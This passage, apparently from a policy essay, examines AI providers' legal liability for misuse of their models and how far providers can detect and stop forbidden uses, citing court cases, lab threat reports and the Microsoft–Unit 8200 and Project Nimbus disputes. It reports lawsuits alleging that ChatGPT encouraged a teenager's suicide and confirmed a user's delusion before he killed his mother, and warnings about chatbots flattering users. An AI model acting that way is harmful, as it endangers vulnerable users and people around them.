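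Polaroid's withdrawal may have mattered more as an example to other companies. It was among the first large American companies to leave South Africa over apartheid, and Hunter's campaign was an early part of the movement that persuaded many others to leave in the 1980s. Nobody can say how much of that movement would have happened anyway. Polaroid also sold film, which customers use up, so ending supply could eventually make the cameras useless, whereas a model keeps working without updates. The South African government could not credibly claim that voters should decide, because it denied most of its people the vote. The Pentagon can make that argument, so a provider that refuses to sell to it needs a better answer than Polaroid did.

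## When is a provider legally liable for a buyer's misuse?

Someone harmed by a buyer's misuse may sue the provider, usually in tort, the part of civil law that makes wrongdoers compensate the people they injure. The victim may sue the provider rather than the buyer because the buyer is bankrupt, anonymous or immune from suit, while the provider is easy to find and may have billions of dollars. But courts have been reluctant to make one party pay for what another chose to do.

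### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A claimant must prove that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates.

Reasonable care depends partly on cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant who fails to take a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking the identity of everyone who asks a model about dangerous pathogens costs $1 million a year and removes a 1 per cent annual chance of a $500 million loss. The check prevents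 an average of $5 million in losses a year, more than it costs, so a provider that skips it is careless by Hand's test. Judges usually give juries a vaguer test based on what a reasonably careful person would have done.

In misuse cases, the claimant's hardest task is often to show that the seller owed them a duty of care. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. In 2001 New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. Yet in 1997 the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover damages for negligent entrustment from Kmart, which had sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot her. Kmart's clerk had dealt with the dangerous customer in person, whereas the gun makers knew only that some of their guns would reach criminals.

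An AI provider with millions of anonymous users is in roughly the same position as the gun makers. Its position moves closer to Kmart's if it keeps serving an account after its staff have flagged the user for planning an attack.

Providers can also argue that the buyer's crime, rather than the sale, caused the injury. Older cases often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. Modern courts generally ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and they do not excuse a defendant if the crime is the risk that made its conduct careless. In 1970, for example, a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for a robber's attack on a tenant in a hallway because the landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse.

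A use policy can hurt the provider's defense because it shows a jury which misuses the provider foresaw. But the provider can still argue that it had no practical way to tell which customer would attack whom. Ramakrishnan points out that a general model has a vast range of foreseeable misuses, which makes each one harder to guard against and the whole range harder to insure.

Commentators disagree about how far the duty should extend. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never pay for misuse, but accepts that judges may have to limit the duty, or dismiss weak claims early, so that fear of lawsuits does not suppress useful models.

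The type of harm can also prevent liability. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If the agency in the earlier example profiles ten million people, most of them will suffer no physical injury and lose no money. Negligence law therefore gives them little protection, even though the provider may consider the profiling illegitimate regardless of the damage it does.

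Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to some of these harms when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. That reform would be sensible, but it would not help people whom an agency profiles lawfully.

### Product liability and the suits against OpenAI

Under product liability law, a claimant can sometimes win without proving carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant sells such products commercially, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury. Depending on the state, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

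A model that follows a criminal's instructions may be working as its provider designed it, so a claimant would have to argue that the lack of a refusal or filter was a defect. This argument is fairly strong if rival models had a cheap filter that would have stopped the crime, but much weaker if nobody knows how to remove the dangerous ability without damaging useful ones.

It is also unclear whether a model is a product. By Ramakrishnan's account, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let the suit go ahead and treated the company's app as a product for some of her claims. The court decided only that she would have a valid claim if she could prove her allegations. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to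 settle the case and four similar ones, so no jury heard them.

Even if models are products, product liability law fits some of the sales in this dispute poorly. Courts have hesitated to hold the maker of a non-defective component strictly liable when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product. A provider whose model runs inside a contractor's intelligence platform could argue that it supplied only a component. Product liability also requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover many open releases of model weights or harm from a stolen model.

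Most current suits against OpenAI concern what its chatbot said to users. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model before a Google release. OpenAI replied in court that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and had taken reasonable precautions.

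A suit filed in December 2025 is closer to a claim over misuse, because the victim was not the user. It alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. The complaint also accuses Microsoft of approving the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Like the Raines' claims, these allegations are unproven.

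In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, warning that chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions could break state law. An attorney general who sues over deceptive marketing often has an easier case to prove than a bereaved family does, because consumer protection laws generally do not require proof that the deception caused a particular death.

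The suits against OpenAI mainly concern the behavior of a model that ran on the company's own computers. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide, a jury should be able to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Neither rule would do much for people harmed because a government used a model to sort tax records and the model sorted them accurately.

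### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive settles the dispute over whether software is a product by expressly including software and AI systems, even those that customers use through the cloud.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they can reasonably be expected to use it. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant. A contract with the buyer cannot remove the injured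 person's right to claim.

The directive helps victims when misuse exploits a flaw. If a hacker takes over an AI system because its developer left a security hole, the hacker's crime does not reduce what the developer owes the victims. The directive helps much less when a buyer misuses a model that has no defect. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A breach of privacy alone is not enough, so most of the people in the agency's profiles would again have no claim under it. European data protection law gives some people a separate claim, mainly against whoever decides how to use their data, but it largely excludes national security activities.

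Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also exempt. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims, which might have covered more cases of misuse, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite in a city generally has to pay for the damage, however carefully they worked. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The claimant has to prove only that the activity caused the harm.

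The rule is appealing for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but courts have generally applied it to those who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. A quarry that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, while the shop that sold the dynamite usually is not. Judges have rejected strict liability for gun sellers, reasoning that the danger comes from improper use. It will also become harder to argue that models with dangerous abilities are uncommon as more companies develop them.

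Legislators could change the rule, and Ramakrishnan asks whether they should. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. Strict liability for every misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, which he finds highly implausible. Legislators could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, but these are hard to define. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably qualifies. The ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code is a less clear case, especially since defenders need it to repair those weaknesses.

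Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law leaves a gap when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court cannot then identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have accepted similar reasoning about drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous system because it could not make the system safe.

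Ramakrishnan is probably right about a developer that knew of a large danger and went ahead with the release. Weil's argument is stronger when enormous harm was possible but unlikely, because the benefits of the release may then make it look reasonable, even though the victims get no compensation.

### Secondary liability

The forms of liability discussed so far concern the provider's own carelessness or its own product. Secondary liability would hold the provider responsible for the buyer's wrongful act because the provider helped. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is one of the latest in a line of cases that began with a dispute over a video recorder.

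In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected film studios' claim that Sony was liable for copyright infringement by customers who copied programmes with its Betamax recorder. The Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. A general AI model easily passes this test.

In *Grokster* (2005), the Court decided that lawful uses do not protect a company that encourages unlawful ones. Two companies distributed file-sharing software that people could use legally, but they advertised it to users of an earlier piracy service and made more money as copying increased. A provider that advertised its model to stalkers as a good way to track people would face a similar risk of liability.

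In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism by letting the group's supporters use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family. It held that a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it consciously and culpably takes part in a wrong to help it succeed. The platforms had given the group no special treatment and had little connection to the attack.

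Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided the dealers who illegally supplied its drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the makers knew some illegal sales took place. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and selling to dealers in general while doing too little to stop those who broke the law was not aiding and abetting.

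*Cox* concerned a seller that had received specific warnings. Cox was an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its customers' connections. In that period, Cox ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

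In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution could suffice.

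Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule went too far. She imagined a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because another company cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability. She would have kept the common law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable even without wanting anyone to die.

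Sotomayor's view is closer to ordinary moral judgement and to the account of complicity discussed earlier. But for now, the majority's rule protects a provider that knows of copyright infringement on its service but does not intend it. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, thinks the decision may also affect generative AI services. The comparison is imperfect because an internet provider only carries data, while a model may write the infringing text itself. A claimant could then argue that the model's provider infringes directly.

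*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not decide when a provider is liable for helping with a cyberattack or an illegal search. State courts decide what counts as aiding and abetting under state law, and many still ask whether the defendant knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* suggest that a provider faces little risk of liability just for knowing that some of its many customers are criminals. The risk grows if it learns what a particular customer is doing and keeps giving that customer special help, such as engineers who adapt the model to the task.

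A use policy may protect an AI provider against a claim that it encouraged misuse, even if the provider enforces the policy weakly. Cox had prohibited infringement in its customer contracts and sent warnings, which helped show that it had not encouraged infringement, even though it rarely cut anyone off. In a negligence case, however, the same policy could count against the provider as evidence that it foresaw the harm.

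An unrestricted-use term, such as "all lawful purposes", also gives the provider some protection. Secondary liability requires the buyer to have committed a legal wrong, so the provider isn't secondarily liable for aiding an agency's lawful search. If the search turns out to be unlawful, the provider can argue that the contract never permitted it. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance uses that may well be lawful, so accepting the Pentagon's term would probably have added little to its legal risk from them.

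The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) shows that even a seller accused of deliberately building a tool for persecution may escape liability. Followers of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued the American technology company Cisco. They allege that it helped design and build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that enabled the Chinese authorities to find, arrest and torture them. According to their complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing materials to serve the campaign against the movement, and its engineers in California kept improving the system. If these allegations are true, Cisco encouraged the wrong and tailored its product to it, the two things that would have made an internet provider liable in *Cox*.

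No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute does not allow judges to create new kinds of claims, so these plaintiffs could not sue under it. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The Court held that the act does not cover people who only help the torturer.

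The majority argued that Congress should decide whether to allow such suits, since they may damage relations with foreign governments. That is a serious concern when an American judge would have to rule on China's conduct, but it leaves victims dependent on a legislature that has little reason to act for foreigners. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that companies had faced years of costly litigation over such claims and that the decision has largely ended that risk. Plaintiffs can still try state law or foreign courts, but an AI provider that sells to a repressive government now faces much less risk of liability in American federal courts.

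### When the buyer is a government

Suppose a model helps the US military choose targets abroad, and a strike kills a family whose house the model misidentified. Their relatives cannot sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many ordinary injuries, such as those caused by a careless postal driver. But it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, from wartime combat or from officials' policy judgements, and the strike may fall under all three exclusions. The military sometimes makes voluntary payments to victims' families, but the families have no right to them.

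Soldiers also face a barrier, because since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred them from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. The relatives and the soldiers may therefore try to sue the companies that supplied the system.

The companies have their own defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that his son died because the escape hatch opened outwards instead of inwards. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Without this rule, people could challenge the government's choice of design by suing the supplier.

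The provider of a standard commercial model usually could not rely on the defence in *Boyle*, because the government did not specify how to build the model. The Court reasoned similarly about stock equipment, giving the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity, so the maker remains responsible for building it safely. A provider has a better defence if the Pentagon orders it to remove a particular refusal and it does so after explaining the danger. The defence therefore rewards providers for warning the government, and it gives more protection to a provider that removes a safeguard on government orders than to a provider that omits it on its own initiative.

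The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) limited how far contractors can rely on this protection. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required and had let him take tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb. A lower court dismissed Hencely's suit, holding that state law could not apply to a contractor working under military command in wartime combat.

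The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a contractor has a defence when the government ordered or authorised the conduct, but not simply because the contractor was working in a war zone. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state juries should not judge security at a wartime military base, since the military had accepted some of the danger when it required contractors to hire Afghans.

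Applied to an AI provider, *Hencely* separates the provider's own failures from the buyer's decisions. If the provider concealed that its model misidentifies one house in fifty, victims' relatives could argue that they are suing over the concealment, which nobody ordered. Their case would be much weaker if the provider had disclosed the error rate and a commander had accepted it, because the suit would then challenge a military decision and a court would probably dismiss it. The ruling therefore helps in suits against careless providers but does little about misuse by the government itself.

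Secrecy can end a case before a court reaches these questions. Five men sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to other countries to be tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, six to five, because trying it would have risked revealing state secrets. An AI provider whose model runs on classified systems could benefit from the same rule.

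People whom a government only watches have even fewer options. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls could not sue, because they could not show that it had done so or certainly would. Proof of a violation may not be enough either. Federal agencies discovered one pilot's HIV status by comparing their records on pilots with those on benefit recipients. He sued under the Privacy Act, but the Court ruled in 2012 that the act does not make the government pay for mental distress. Most people the agency profiled would have the same problem, and would probably never learn that the profiles existed.

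An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Software companies often require business customers to indemnify them against claims over the customers' use of the product. US law generally stops federal agencies from granting open-ended indemnities, because Congress has not approved the spending. A 1958 law makes an exception for some defence contracts involving unusually hazardous risks. If an AI provider obtained such an indemnity, an injured person could still sue the provider and would be more likely to get paid. But taxpayers would bear the cost, so the provider would have less reason to be careful.

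Government buyers have some good reasons for these protections. A commander who feared a lawsuit over every mistake might hesitate when delay could kill people, and contractors might charge far more or refuse essential work. However, each protection rests on the assumption that some other remedy exists. *Boyle* protects the supplier because the decision was the government's, while immunity protects the government from having to defend that decision in court. The relatives of the family killed by the strike can therefore lose their cases against both without any court considering whether the strike was justified.

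### Should providers have to pay?

A strong argument against provider liability draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A buyer can prevent deliberate misuse by choosing not to commit it, while the provider would have to study thousands of customers and might still miss the dangerous one. The argument is persuasive when the victim can sue the buyer and the buyer can pay.

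The argument for holding the buyer responsible is much weaker when the law cannot reach the buyer. Holding a government agency with legal immunity responsible, or a hacker who cannot pay damages, does not prevent harm, even if they could easily have avoided causing it. It is then better to ask whether the provider could have prevented the harm with reasonable precautions. It often could if it ran the model on its own computers and had already received a warning, but much less often if the model ran on a closed government network.

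Opponents also warn that liability would deprive the public of useful tools. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. He adds that lawsuits have probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

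English judges answered this argument in 1880, in a case about a steam engine that set fire to a haystack. They reasoned that if the engine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, its owner should stop using it. But this works properly only if the owner also receives all the benefits, and much of the value of an AI provider's model goes to users and the people they help. Weil would correct for this with government subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse the question about medicine, because each risky answer would still expose the developer to a lawsuit and earn it almost nothing.

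This is a good argument against making providers pay for all misuse, but not against negligence liability, which takes the benefits into account. A provider that answered the medical question sensibly should win its case, while one that ignored repeated warnings about a particular user should lose. The system is still far from ideal because trials are expensive, juries make mistakes, and no provider could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars.

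Liability also affects how much a provider wants to know. Test results and records of customers' requests can show that it took care, but they can also prove that it knew of a danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack can more easily trace the model used if it ran on the provider's own service, which can keep logs, than if the provider had published the weights. A provider worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find that releasing the weights was itself careless, but the victims still have to prove which model the attacker used.

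## Can a provider detect and stop a forbidden use?

Whether a provider could reasonably have prevented a buyer's misuse depends on what it could see and what it could switch off, and both depend mainly on where the model runs.

Before a sale, the provider can prohibit a use in the contract, check who the customer is and train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is running, the provider may be able to filter requests and answers, review usage records and suspend the customer. It can also change how later versions behave.

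A provider that controls access has milder options than suspension. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, suggest limiting how many answers customers can get per hour, or turning off one feature, before withdrawing a whole model. This matters because a full shutdown also hurts the customers who did nothing wrong.

### Which means survive delivery

| Means | Provider's own service | Another company's cloud | Closed government network | Transferred weights |
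|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes, alongside the cloud company's terms | Yes, but the provider relies on the buyer's word | On paper |
| Identity checks | Yes | Partly the cloud company's job | Once, before the sale | Before the transfer, if at all |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the installed version | Until the holder retrains the model |
| Filters | Yes | Depends on who runs them | Only if the buyer runs them | Only if the holder runs them |
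| Review of usage | Yes | Limited | No | No |
| Suspension | Yes | Usually with the cloud company's help | No | No |
| Changes in later versions | Yes | Yes, once customers switch | Only if the buyer installs them | The old copy keeps working |

A cloud company often knows the customer better than the AI provider does, but it may have promised not to read the customer's data. The provider usually cannot see requests or cut off access on a closed network, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

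Providers loosen trained refusals for military customers, because a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an army. Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, quotes Anthropic's court complaint, which describes a model "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Nossel sees a conflict here between the company's ethical image and its military business. Trained refusals also seem well suited to a closed network, because they come with the model wherever it runs, but loosening them makes them weakest where the provider has few other safeguards.

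Once a provider transfers the model's weights, it loses almost all ability to detect or stop a forbidden use. It can still sue a named buyer that breaks its promises, if it finds out, and it can withhold the next version. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

### What a request reveals

Suppose somebody gives a model 300 pages of one person's messages and asks for a summary of whom that person met and when. The same request, word for word, could come from a court clerk preparing for a trial, a hospital tracing the contacts of an infectious patient, or a secret police force looking for a dissident's friends.

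To tell them apart, the provider would need to know who is asking, how they got the messages and what they will do with the answer. Checking the customer's identity helps if the customer is a hospital, but much less if it is a government agency that does both legitimate and forbidden work, perhaps in the same office.

A large project can also consist of many tasks that each look harmless. This doesn't require deception, since offices normally divide work this way. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts that produced political content under fake identities also asked for routine clerical help, such as formatting data for worksheets.

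Routine requests sometimes reveal a forbidden project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model despite the refusal, and that it belonged to a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff. OpenAI learned far more from these harmless-looking editing requests than from the request that the model refused.

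### Ten forbidden uses in a million

Rare misuse is hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are forbidden, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10 but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work, to check them all. A large provider receives many millions of requests a day.

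How the provider should use such a detector depends on the harm. If the 9 requests might help someone make a biological weapon, the provider could reasonably block all 10,009 flagged requests automatically and apologise to the innocent customers. Terminating a ministry's contract over a flag would be unreasonable, because the flag has a one-in-1,100 chance of being right.

The agency in the earlier example held back only if its chance of getting caught exceeded 0.4. Even if a detector flags 90 per cent of forbidden requests, the chance of catching any one of them is lower, because someone also has to examine the alarm. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 10,009 alarms and choose them at random, each forbidden request has about a 9 per cent chance of being reviewed. With ten such requests, the chance that at least one is reviewed is about 61 per cent. This figure is optimistic because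 it assumes that the detector's misses are independent, and a detector that misses one request will probably miss similar ones.

Reviewers can do better by grouping alarms by customer. A customer who makes 1,000 ordinary requests sets off about 10 false alarms, so one who sets off 300 with the same number of requests stands out. Grouping makes it easier to notice an agency searching ten million people's records than one compiling a secret dossier on a single judge. But reviewers still have to work out what the requests are for.

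### What the laboratories count

Providers catch a lot of misuse on their own services. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. About 398,000 of the banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

Anthropic reversed about 11 per cent of the bans that users appealed, which is less than 0.4 per cent of all bans. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because appeals come from some users who broke the rules and not from everyone who was wrongly banned.

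The total is also a poor measure of dangerous misuse. It includes accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and it isn't broken down by type of violation. One operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The large increase in 2026 could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a few operators with many accounts.

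The laboratories also publish case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance and the development of conventional weapons. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

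Some of these discoveries depended on outsiders. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. A provider can expect few such leads about activity on a classified network.

No provider can count the misuse it missed, and the harm done by the misuse it found is often uncertain. In one romance scam, the scammers' own messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Providers' counts of misuse also leave out use they cannot observe, including most use of published weights and of models on closed networks, so the counts are least informative about the government buyers at issue here.

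### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. The *Guardian* and the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that from 2022 the unit stored intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (summarised in Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

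Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, and announced in May 2025 that, based on what it knew then, it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. The *Guardian* published its report on 6 August. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and had not opened the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such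 records can show how much a customer stores and which services it uses, but not whose phone calls are in the files.

Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Those commitments are valuable to ordinary customers, who do not want a cloud company reading their files, but here they also kept Microsoft from seeing a use that its terms prohibited. If the press reports are right, the programme began about three years before it was discovered, and the discovery depended on people with inside knowledge talking to journalists. In a similar hypothetical case that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023, a provider learns from investigative reporters that its model is helping to destabilise a small country.

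Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the *Guardian* report, but it may have stopped very little. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that operations were unharmed. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. The officials had good reason to play down the loss, but their account is plausible because moving stored files is a familiar task.

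Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's findings did not change after September, and that the company gave the Israeli defence ministry a chance to show that the disabled services complied with Microsoft's terms. Microsoft has since begun to strengthen the reviews it does before signing national security contracts, and employees can now report concerns anonymously. Both changes should help Microsoft learn more from its staff and its customers' plans, but neither lets it see what a customer stores.

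### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may not be able to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a *+972 Magazine* article republished by The Wire, describes leaked Israeli finance ministry documents about the contract. According to these documents, the companies are barred from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms of service, and would face heavy financial penalties for doing so. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

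Google apparently understood this before it signed. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal assessment from before the contract award, in which Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired, advised the company to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and Google would have little opportunity to leave.

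The companies and the government dispute parts of this account. Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that Google's general terms do not apply. Israel's finance ministry says the suggestion that it makes suppliers break the law is baseless, but it will not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot check the whole contract, though leaks from both Google and the ministry support the same conclusion.

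A contract like this removes the threat of termination. The agency in the earlier example would lose nothing if the provider caught it, so even perfect detection would not deter it.

Israel understandably wanted such terms, because Nimbus serves much of the government and officials worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead the companies to cut off service. *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, argues that Microsoft could leave easily because it had a standard commercial contract and stored the data abroad. Nimbus keeps most of its data in Israel and sends disputes to arbitration.

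According to The Wire, Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept the conditions. If so, a provider that insists on being able to stop a forbidden use may lose the sale to one that does not. Microsoft's withdrawal probably gave other governments a reason to ask for terms like Israel's.

### Why buyers resist monitoring

An intelligence agency's questions can be as secret as its files. If an analyst asks a model for everything known about a foreign engineer, anyone who reads the request learns whom the agency is watching. A provider's records of such requests would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

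False alarms make this worse. In the example with a million requests, reviewers had to read about 10,000 innocent requests to find 9 forbidden ones. On a classified system, each of those innocent requests could expose one of the agency's secrets to an outsider for no benefit.

The buyer also fears that a supplier able to stop a system might do so in the middle of an operation, perhaps by mistake. The kind of false alarm that blocks a student's homework for an hour could leave a military unit without warning of an attack. An enemy that broke into the provider's computers might also be able to shut the system down. Berger thinks technology companies can be a useful check on surveillance, since courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies. But he warns that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if those suppliers can withdraw without notice.

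O'Brien and colleagues propose reducing the danger by agreeing on possible restrictions with customers in advance and arranging backup systems. In their hypothetical case, the provider exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, from the limits it places on everyone else. A defence ministry would want the same exemption, but it may also be the customer whose conduct worries the provider most.

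### Notice, auditors and inspectors

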